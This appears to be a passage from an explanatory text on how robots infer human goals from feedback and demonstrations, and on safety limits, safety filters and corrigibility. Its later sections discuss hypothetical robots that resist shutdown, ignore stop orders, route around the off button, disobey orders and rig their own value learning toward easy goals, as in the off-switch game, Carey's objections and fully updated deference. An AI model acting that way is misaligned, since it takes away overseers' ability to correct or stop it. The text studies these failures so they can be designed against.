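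People can change their habit of giving more positive than negative feedback if it doesn't work. In the grid experiment, most trainers gave more negative than positive feedback when γ was 0.99 or 1. One person, whose learner had a γ of 0.9, reported that the robot hardly responded to rewards and that "only [the punishment] key stroke worked."

Sophie's teachers also used rewards to suggest what she should do next. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it stood empty on the shelf, presumably meaning "pick this up". Sophie's algorithm credited the reward to whatever she had just done, so if she had just put down the eggs, she became more likely to put down eggs in future.

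Thomaz and Breazeal then changed the robot to suit the way people taught. They gave people a separate way to direct Sophie's attention to an object and changed the algorithm so that this guidance influenced her next action. In a second study, Sophie learned the task with fewer actions and attempts, and failed less often.

Negative feedback was also ambiguous, since it could mean that the last action was bad or that Sophie should now correct it. A later version of Sophie tried to undo an action after negative feedback, and learned faster. According to CogSci Summaries, a site that condenses published papers, this also helped people feel that she was not ignoring their criticism.

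### Praise that changes as the robot improves

If people judge a robot relative to its usual behaviour, the same action can earn praise on one day and criticism on another. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10 points. The middle action is about 5 points better than usual when the robot nearly always takes the worst action, but about 5 points worse than usual once it nearly always takes the best. A robot that assumed the teacher's standard never changed would average the two judgements and conclude that she didn't care whether it took the middle action.

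MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people teach like this. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal by a short route without crossing certain squares. The dog followed a fixed program. On its first two walks it behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the trainer's group, but on the third it always took the acceptable route. People rated each step between −50 and 50. The table shows their ratings for the first step of the third walk, which was identical for all three groups.

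| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People who had seen a bad dog tended to praise the same step that the other two groups tended to criticize. People criticized the acceptable dog even though it had got no worse. The advantage would have been about zero, so they were not simply reporting it. They may have wanted to discourage a dog that kept taking a detour.

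The researchers then compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot with a camera. One of them trained it to do five things, such as following a ball, and COACH learned each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but tended to forget what it had learned. In one test with TAMER, the robot learned to stay still near a ball after a rapid series of rewards, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward because the reward was weaker than TAMER had predicted. The trainer knew how COACH worked and used techniques that suited it, so the comparison doesn't show how well an untrained person would do with either method.

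COACH also assumes that the teacher knows how the robot currently behaves. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges if the feedback equals the advantage. But a teacher can only estimate the robot's policy from the actions she has seen, and she may still praise it for avoiding a mistake it stopped making some time ago.

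### Demonstrations meant to teach

A person may also demonstrate a task differently if she knows the robot is learning from her. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) call a person literal if she does the task well, and pedagogic if she chooses the demonstration the robot can learn the most from. A robot can assume its teacher is literal or pedagogic.

In their example, a robot already knows that it may walk on the pavement and wants to find out whether it may walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal person uses either surface equally often, while a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to make the point. If grass is forbidden, both use the pavement. Suppose the robot gives the two possibilities equal priors and sees someone use the pavement. If it assumes a literal teacher, the probability that grass is forbidden is

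$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{2}{3}$$

A robot that assumes a pedagogic teacher gives probability 1 to grass being forbidden, because such a teacher would have used the grass if she could. If the person is literal and grass is allowed, this robot is certain of something false, while a robot that assumes a literal teacher is only unsure. The mistaken robot can't recover even if she later crosses the grass, because neither of its hypotheses would fit everything it has seen.

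Milli and Dragan proved that assuming a pedagogic teacher is the riskier mistake in any task where the person and the robot share a goal. Let U be how well the two do together. Its first subscript gives the kind of person and its second the kind of robot, with P for pedagogic and L for literal. Then

$$U_{PP} \ge U_{PL} \ge U_{LL} \ge U_{LP}$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best robot for a pedagogic teacher. The second holds because a pedagogic teacher, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal teacher does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best robot for a literal teacher. A literal robot with a pedagogic teacher (second place) therefore never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal teacher (last place).

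They checked this with existing data from 60 people who had crossed a grid with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. In half the conditions, only the person's own score mattered. In the other half, people knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and that the learner's score would add to their bonus. As the theory predicts, robots inferred the reward function significantly less often when they mistook literal people for teachers than when they made the opposite mistake.

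The theory also predicts that the pedagogic robot will do best when people are trying to teach, but it did slightly, though not significantly, worse than the literal one. One reason may be that the pedagogic model described only 70% of these people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mix of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. That fall was too small to explain the result, so people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

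A more accurate model of people did not fix the problem. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show why a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse at inferring goals. Two models try to explain nine demonstrations, each made with one of two goals. The first model gives the demonstrations four times the probability that the second gives them, mostly because it correctly predicts how often people give unmistakable demonstrations. Those demonstrations would reveal the goal under either model. For the three ambiguous demonstrations, the first model gives both goals equal odds, while the second favours the goal that was correct in two of the three. The second model therefore gives the correct set of goals a higher probability, 14.8% compared with 12.5%.

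Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of giving them more elaborate theories about teachers. An experiment with Leonardo, a humanoid robot at MIT, gives this some support. Eighteen people taught it the names of three buttons and then had it switch them on. For half of them, the robot looked at the button they were pointing to and shrugged when it was confused. In sessions with at least two errors, this group took 112 seconds on average, compared with 293 seconds for the other half, whose robot gave no such signs.

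### Why behaviour can't separate goals from mistakes

A robot might instead try to learn both what a person wants and what mistakes she makes from her behaviour alone. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that this is impossible without further assumptions.

They divide a person into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The robot sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Suppose a woman wants a clear hallway but leaves her shoes there when she is tired. A sensible explanation combines that goal with that weakness, but at least three others fit everything she does:

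| Explanation | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| She wants exactly what she does | 1 for the action she takes, 0 for others | Always picks the best action |
| She wants the opposite | −1 for the action she takes, 0 for others | Always picks the worst action |
| She wants nothing | 0 for everything | Behaves this way whatever the reward |

A robot that accepted the first explanation would leave shoes in the hallway for her. The second would lead it to avoid everything she does, and the third would give it no reason to do anything. More observations don't help, because each explanation can match her behaviour in every situation. The ambiguities in the previous section were milder, since the robot there at least knew how the teacher chose her actions.

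The robot might prefer the simplest explanation. The usual formal measure of simplicity is K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Any explanation that fits also provides a program for her behaviour, since one can run the planner on the reward function. Her behaviour is therefore at most slightly more complex than the explanation:

$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c_1$$

The constant c₁ is the length of the instruction "run p on R". In the other direction, a program for her behaviour needs only a short addition to turn it into any of the three explanations in the table. For "she wants nothing", the addition is "ignore the reward and do this". Writing p′ and R′ for the planner and reward function in one of these explanations gives

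$$K(p', R') \le K(\pi) + c_2 \le K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

The sensible explanation can therefore be at most a fixed amount simpler than the absurd ones, however complicated the person is. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is probably more complex than they are, because it has to distinguish her goals from her mistakes, and predicting her behaviour doesn't require that distinction.

The fixed amount depends on the programming language. A language with human psychology built in might make the sensible explanation the shortest one, but then the robot would get the missing assumption from the language's designer instead of learning it from behaviour.

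### Assuming people's biases or learning them

The theorem allows the assumptions to be modest. If the robot assumes that people choose better options more often than worse ones, it can reject the explanation that the woman wants the opposite. It can also reject the explanation that she wants nothing, provided her choices aren't random. If it also assumes that her goals concern a few features of the house, such as whether the hallway is clear, it can no longer represent "she wants exactly what she does" as a separate rule for every situation. The Boltzmann-rational model with a short list of features makes both assumptions.

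But that model treats mistakes as random, and many are systematic. Suppose a person discounts the future as steeply as the tidying robot with γ at 0.5, so she takes 1 point for something nearby instead of 10 points for boxing a toy five steps later. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 will conclude that she values a boxed toy at less than 1.7 points, since 1.7 × 0.9⁵ is about 1. It will mistake her impatience for a lack of interest in tidiness and leave toys on the floor that it could easily have put away.

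Such biases do less harm if the robot knows about them, and they can even be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a fully rational person would avoid a hole whichever of two rewards she valued more, so her behaviour reveals nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers. The paper also finds that wrongly assuming a person is Boltzmann-rational damages the robot's inference much more than the irrationality itself does.

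Designers can describe known biases by hand or have the robot learn them. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried the second approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate how a demonstrator plans, without specifying a bias in advance. This could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network only approximated planning, and using it in place of an exact planner lost far more accuracy than learning the biases gained. They concluded that robots would need a middle way between learning everything from data and relying on known biases. Better networks might reduce the loss from approximation, but the robot would still need an assumption that separates goals from biases. For example, it could watch a person play games with known scoring and assume that she makes the same kinds of mistakes elsewhere.

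### How much a small error matters

No model of people will be exactly right, so designers need to know how much a small error distorts the inferred reward. Hong and Bhatia (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that one can construct tiny biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. They checked their results in simulation and with data from people.

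A choice between two options shows how both can be true. If the robot uses the Boltzmann-rational model with β at 1, and a person picks option A with probability p, the inferred difference in reward is

$$R_A - R_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If p rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the inferred difference rises from 0 to 0.04. If p rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, a much smaller change in behaviour, the difference rises from 6.9 to 9.2, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. When p is between 0.1 and 0.9, an error of 0.01 in p shifts the difference by at most about 0.1. The robot prefers A whether p is 0.999 or 0.9999, so mistaking one for the other matters only when it has to weigh A against something else, such as the risk of breaking a vase.

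In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate note that the standard models of people are wrong in most applications, and set out to find the exact conditions under which each still leads to an acceptable reward function. In their follow-up, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that even mild errors in the model can lead to very large mistakes about the reward. This is compatible with Hong and Bhatia's encouraging result, because that result holds only under extra assumptions. A designer relying on it has to check that those assumptions hold for the people the robot will learn from.

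## Fixed limits and the acceptance of correction

A robot can infer the wrong goal even if its designers modelled its teacher carefully. Designers therefore also set limits that learning can't change, and try to build robots that let people correct or stop them.

### Limits on force

The simplest limit is a cap on each motor's torque. A short program between the policy and the motor reduces any command that exceeds the cap. The designer can set the cap knowing only the motor and what it moves, so it holds even if the robot is completely wrong about its task.

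A torque cap doesn't prevent every hard collision. If a joint capped at 2 newton-metres swings an arm sideways, and the arm's moment of inertia is 0.5 kilogram-metres squared, the arm can accelerate at 4 radians per second squared. After half a second, a hand 60 centimetres from the joint is moving at 1.2 metres per second, so the designer also needs to limit speed. The cap is a restriction bias, and it excludes useful actions as well as harmful ones. Holding a 2-kilogram pan at the same distance takes about 12 newton-metres, six times the cap.

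### Extending a region known to be safe

A robot that tunes its own controller risks a crash with every new setting. SafeOpt, a form of Bayesian optimisation, starts from a setting that the designers already know to be safe. It uses a Gaussian process to predict a safety measure for other settings, and tries a setting x only if

$$\mu_t(x) - \kappa\,\sigma_t(x) \ge J_{\min}$$

J_min is the lowest safe value of the measure. As in the search for a gait, μ is the prediction and σ its standard deviation, but here the robot subtracts the uncertainty instead of adding it. Each trial reduces the uncertainty about nearby settings, so the permitted region can grow. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) presented the first use of safe Bayesian optimisation on a real robot.

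In an invented example, a drone's safety margin must stay above 0. For untested settings, the designers assume a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The known safe setting has a noise-free measured margin of 5, and κ is 2. A setting with a similarity of 0.8 to the safe one has a predicted margin of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.8. Its lower bound is 4 − 2 × 1.8 = 0.4, so the drone may try it. At a similarity of 0.5, the predicted margin is 2.5 and the standard deviation is 2.6. The lower bound is −2.7, so the drone can't try that setting until it has tried something closer.

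The guarantee relies on the designers' measure of similarity. If two settings have a similarity of 0.5 but the designers assumed 0.8, the drone calculates a 1.3% probability of an unsafe trial when the correct figure is 17%. A single measurement can't reveal the mistake. The guarantee also no longer holds if the starting point becomes unsafe, for example because a propeller is chipped. And if unsafe settings surround the starting region, the drone never reaches a better region beyond them.

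### Filters that override the policy

A safety filter checks every command while the robot is moving and changes any that would lead to danger. Many filters use a control barrier function, which Ames, Xu and colleagues developed with cars in mind (*Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, 2016). The designer writes a function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. If the robot must stay at least 20 centimetres from a wall, h can be its distance from the wall minus 20 centimetres.

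The designer also needs a model of how the robot moves, usually of the form ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. The filter permits only commands that satisfy

$$\nabla h(x)^{\mathsf{T}}\left(f(x) + g(x)\,u\right) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

The left side is the rate at which h would change. The right side sets how fast it may fall, and this limit tightens to zero at the edge of the safe region. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) allows any continuous, strictly increasing function of h that is zero at zero in place of αh, but also uses the simple multiple, which *Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) describes as common in practice. From the permitted commands, the filter picks the one closest to what the policy wanted:

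$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{policy}} \rVert^2$$

Suppose the command is the robot's speed towards the wall and α is 2 per second. At 1.2 metres from the wall, h is 1 metre, so the filter allows up to 2 metres per second. At 70 centimetres it allows 1 metre per second, and at 30 centimetres it allows 0.2. If h starts at h₀, after t seconds it is at least h₀e^(−αt), which never reaches zero. The robot therefore stays out of the last 20 centimetres whatever its policy has learned.

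This proof assumes that the model of the robot's motion is right. If a sloping floor makes the robot drift towards the wall at an extra 0.1 metres per second, a policy that keeps pressing forward will bring it to rest 5 centimetres inside the forbidden strip. A glass door that the sensors can't detect doesn't appear in h.

The filter may also find no permitted command, because safety conditions can conflict with the limits of the motors. For example, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by only 1 metre per second each second. If somebody opens a door 1 metre ahead, no command will prevent a collision. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate in advance where the filter will always have a permitted command, for robots with linear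 equations of motion and safety functions of a similarly simple form.

Even a filter that works perfectly can keep a robot from doing its job. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses three side effects: the robot may stop away from its goal, repeat the same loop forever or keep moving away without limit. For example, if a sofa stands directly between the robot and its goal, the policy may command the robot to go straight ahead while the filter prevents it from getting any closer to the sofa. The permitted command closest to the policy's can then be to stand still, so the robot stays where it is.

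### Rules written in words

Designers can give a robot run by a language model rules in words, including rules nobody has a formula for, such as "don't leave medicine where a child can reach it". *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) opens with Isaac Asimov's 1942 story *Runaround*, in which a robot circles a pool because an order to approach it and a rule to protect itself balance out. The researchers present ASIMOV, a large benchmark of text and images that tests whether models recognise unsafe situations, and use it to compare several existing models.

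The researchers had models generate rules from examples of undesirable situations and then summarise them into a list, called a constitution, instead of writing a few abstract laws as Asimov did. They also had models amend the rules, which could improve agreement with the benchmark's answers for both generated and human-written constitutions. The amendments tended to make rules more general. To give an invented example, an amendment might change "don't put a plastic bowl on a hot stove" to "don't put anything on a surface hot enough to melt or ignite it".

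A more general rule covers more situations but leaves more for the model to infer, such as what melts and whether the surface is hot. Unlike a written rule, a barrier function comes with a proof that holds if its assumptions do. Agreement with a benchmark doesn't show how often a moving robot will follow the rule. The test prompts that Google released with Gemini Robotics 2.5 in 2026 serve a similar purpose and have the same limitation.

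### The off-switch game

Caps, filters and written rules mostly protect against dangers that somebody foresaw. For other dangers, people need to be able to stop the robot. But as Stuart Russell has pointed out, a robot that maximises a fixed reward may have a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't finish its task once it is off.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal could remove this incentive. Their robot tries to maximise what a person values, but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can act immediately without consulting her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer to her by announcing its plan and letting her allow it or switch the robot off.

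Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the person always judges rightly, she allows the plan when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

$$0.6\,(1-e) \times 10 - 0.4\,e \times 10 = 6 - 10e$$

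Deferring loses its advantage over acting when e, the probability that the person is wrong, reaches 0.4. If p, the robot's probability that the plan is good, is at least 0.5, the same calculation gives deferring an advantage of 10(1 − p − e). Deferring is therefore better than acting only when the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot.

| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which the advantage is gone |
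|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot whose prior makes it certain that an action is worth +10 gains nothing by deferring to a perfect judge and loses by deferring to an imperfect one.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always judges rightly. It gains by deferring if it gives some probability to the plan being good and some to it being bad. These results require the person's decision to depend on the plan's value. If a random event such as lightning switched the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth half of 2, which is less than acting would be worth.

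People make mistakes, so a robot shouldn't always defer to them. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer her a big red off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a version of the off-switch problem in which the robot first estimates a person's preferences from what she communicates. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences. The paper therefore warns against machine learning models that don't represent uncertainty.

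Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. More uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from. For example, a tidying robot that asked about every item would be easy to correct, but its owner might prefer to tidy up herself.

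### When obedience works better

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence about a person's goals and then does what seems best for her. If the second robot's assumptions are right, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one. If the person also makes mistakes, it does better, but only by sometimes disobeying her.

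The result changes if the robot lacks a feature that the person cares about. Suppose a robot can carry soup at low, medium or high speed but can represent only two goals, "faster is better" and "slower is better". The person orders medium speed because the soup gets cold at low speed and spills at high speed. Neither goal makes medium speed the best choice, so the robot will never obey, however often she repeats the order.

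Milli and colleagues simulated robots that chose among ten actions described by ten features. Robots that lacked some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they would have been with the correct features, and still learned to do better than one that always obeyed. This suggests giving a robot too many features rather than too few, although a robot with many features is less likely to detect that one is missing.

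A robot can estimate what a person wants by averaging over all possible goals, weighted by its posterior, or by using the maximum likelihood estimate, which is the goal that makes the person's orders most probable, regardless of the prior. Averaging gives the best results if every assumption is right. But a robot that uses maximum likelihood is at least as likely to follow the first order as one that averages, and its actions don't change if it misjudges how reliable the person is.

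Milli and colleagues used this property to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether it would have followed each one if that had been the only order it received. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass this check. If the robot often fails it, it keeps obeying. In simulation, this test improved the results of robots with missing features without making the others worse.

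### Errors that the robot cannot doubt

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that uncertainty about the goal helps only if the robot's assumptions are right. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows.) In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth either 2 or −50. The person knows which value is correct, and the robot considers both equally likely.

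In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It is still uncertain about θ, but the risky action looks better either way, so it ignores any order to stop. A faulty robot and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which loses the person an average of 2.5 points per game. This is more than she can win in the other cases, so her average result is negative whatever she orders. If the designers instead program the robot to shut down on command, she can average 0.9.

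The robot may find a way around that command, for example by choosing a route on which nobody can press the button. Designers could reward it for shutting down, but if the reward were too large, it would switch itself off even when it was working properly. They could try to make the reward exactly equal to what the robot expects to earn by continuing. In Carey's example, this stops working if the robot gains even slightly more reward than it loses by avoiding the button.

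Carey also found a gap in Milli and colleagues' test for missing features. Suppose the robot's software can't distinguish two actions, a good one and a bad one, and always carries out the bad one. While the person keeps ordering the good action, the robot's predictions seem perfect. It passes the test, stops obeying and performs the bad action from then on. If the good action is shutting down, nobody can ever order the robot to stop.

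Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module, because engineers could never check the rest of the robot as thoroughly. An emergency stop that cuts power to the motors is a simple version. The robot must also have no reason to disable the module, and Carey doesn't show how to ensure this, though he thinks it feasible. Relying on the robot's own reasoning still requires demanding conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL robot will shut down when it should if four conditions hold, including that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the robot knows everything she has observed.

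### Whether learning uses up the uncertainty

In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into an objection to the whole approach. The robot defers because it is uncertain about the goal, and learning reduces that uncertainty. A robot that expects to learn the goal later already has a reason to avoid shutdown.

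Suppose a tidying robot is sorting toys by size when its owner reaches for the off switch. It concludes that size is the wrong rule and that she is equally likely to want them sorted by colour or by who owns them. The right rule is worth 10 and the wrong one 0. If she switches the robot off and tidies up herself, the result is worth 7.

| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guesses one rule | 5 |
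| Sorts half the toys by each rule | 5 |
| Lets her switch it off | 7 |
| Avoids shutdown, watches her, then uses the right rule | 10, minus the cost of watching |

The robot would choose shutdown over the first two options, as the argument for uncertainty predicts, but it would prefer the last option if the penalty for watching is less than 3. This would do little harm if one of the two rules were right. But if she wanted the robot to stop because it was waking the baby, neither rule is her goal, and more observation will only make the robot more confident about how to sort the toys.

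*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) contains an exchange about this between Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and co-wrote the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replies that "keep running and watch" is also an action, so the robot should let the person veto it unless the robot is certain that she would not object. A tidying robot that thought she might mind the noise would have a reason to stop. Russell thinks a robot can become certain of a very bad goal only if its prior gave every better goal zero probability. He adds that a small error may be tolerable, because if the robot's final goal gives people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than without its help.

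Yudkowsky answers that a robot stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks any learning rule people can now write down would lead to a goal far from what they value. A machine with a perfect rule wouldn't need correction, but it still wouldn't accept any. If the designers had made a mistake in the rule, the machine wouldn't let them fix it.

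The article concludes that Russell and Carey disagree about whether a robot can end up with a wrong model of people's goals that it can't correct. A robot with a short list of features clearly can. After two pushes, the coffee-carrying robot without a laptop feature was 90% sure of the wrong goal. If it played the off-switch game with that confidence, it would override anyone it expected to be wrong more than 10% of the time. Russell's reply is stronger for a robot that considers a very wide range of goals, but Carey points out that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and goals is intractable.

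### Learning what to value

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, described agents that learn their goals as they go. Such an agent starts with a set of possible utility functions U, which score whole histories of what it has seen and done. It judges a history h by the average

$$\sum_U P(U \mid h)\,U(h)$$

P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given the history h. The agent's own actions are part of that history, so it can raise its score by making an easier goal look right as well as by achieving more. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) examined this problem for agents that update their values from experience.

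Suppose a robot's goal is whatever the first person it asks tells it to do. A parent will say "tidy up", and the robot can earn 4 points by putting away four toys. A teenager will say "keep still", which is easy and earns 10. The robot will therefore ask the teenager, even if the trip loses it a point under either goal, since 9 is still more than 4. But the trip makes no sense under either goal, because keeping still from the start would score one point more under both than making the trip and then keeping still.

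Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, showed that an agent that learns its reward function while optimising for it can make such dominated decisions. It may also refuse to learn, or "learn" things it already knows. They defined two properties that a learning process should have. In an unriggable process, the agent can't steer learning towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. One way to express this is that the average learned reward function,

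$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h)\,R$$

must be the same for every policy π. The robot that chooses whom to ask violates this condition, because asking the parent always produces one reward function and asking the teenager always produces the other.

In an uninfluenceable process, the robot learns about its reward function only by learning facts about the world:

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_w P(R \mid w)\,P(w \mid h)$$

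Here w is a possible world, and P(R | w) is the designer's prior on which reward function R is right in that world. The robot can collect more or less evidence about w, but it can't change the fact it is trying to discover. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, and that the reverse is also true if the set of possible worlds is large enough.

The designers could apply this by making the goal depend on what the household wants, regardless of who answers the robot's question. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.8 that the household wants tidying. It knows that the parent reports the household's wishes correctly 90% of the time and that the teenager always says "keep still". The teenager's answer therefore leaves the probability at 0.8. The parent has a 0.74 probability of saying "tidy up", which would raise the robot's estimate to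 0.97, and a 0.26 probability of saying "keep still", which would lower it to 0.31. The average of these two estimates, weighted by the probability of each answer, is also 0.8.

The robot can no longer expect to make the easy goal more likely by choosing whom to ask. If it asks the teenager, it will then tidy up, with an expected score of 3.2 points. If it asks the parent, it can choose its action to suit the answer, which raises the expected score to 4.7, so it now has a reason to ask the parent, who knows more.

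The designers still have to supply the right assumptions about the people. If they assume that the teenager is as reliable as the parent, the robot has no reason to prefer either and may ask whoever is closer. If it asks the teenager, its probability that the household wants tidying falls to 0.31 and it stands still. The robot has then learned the wrong goal even though it did not steer its learning.
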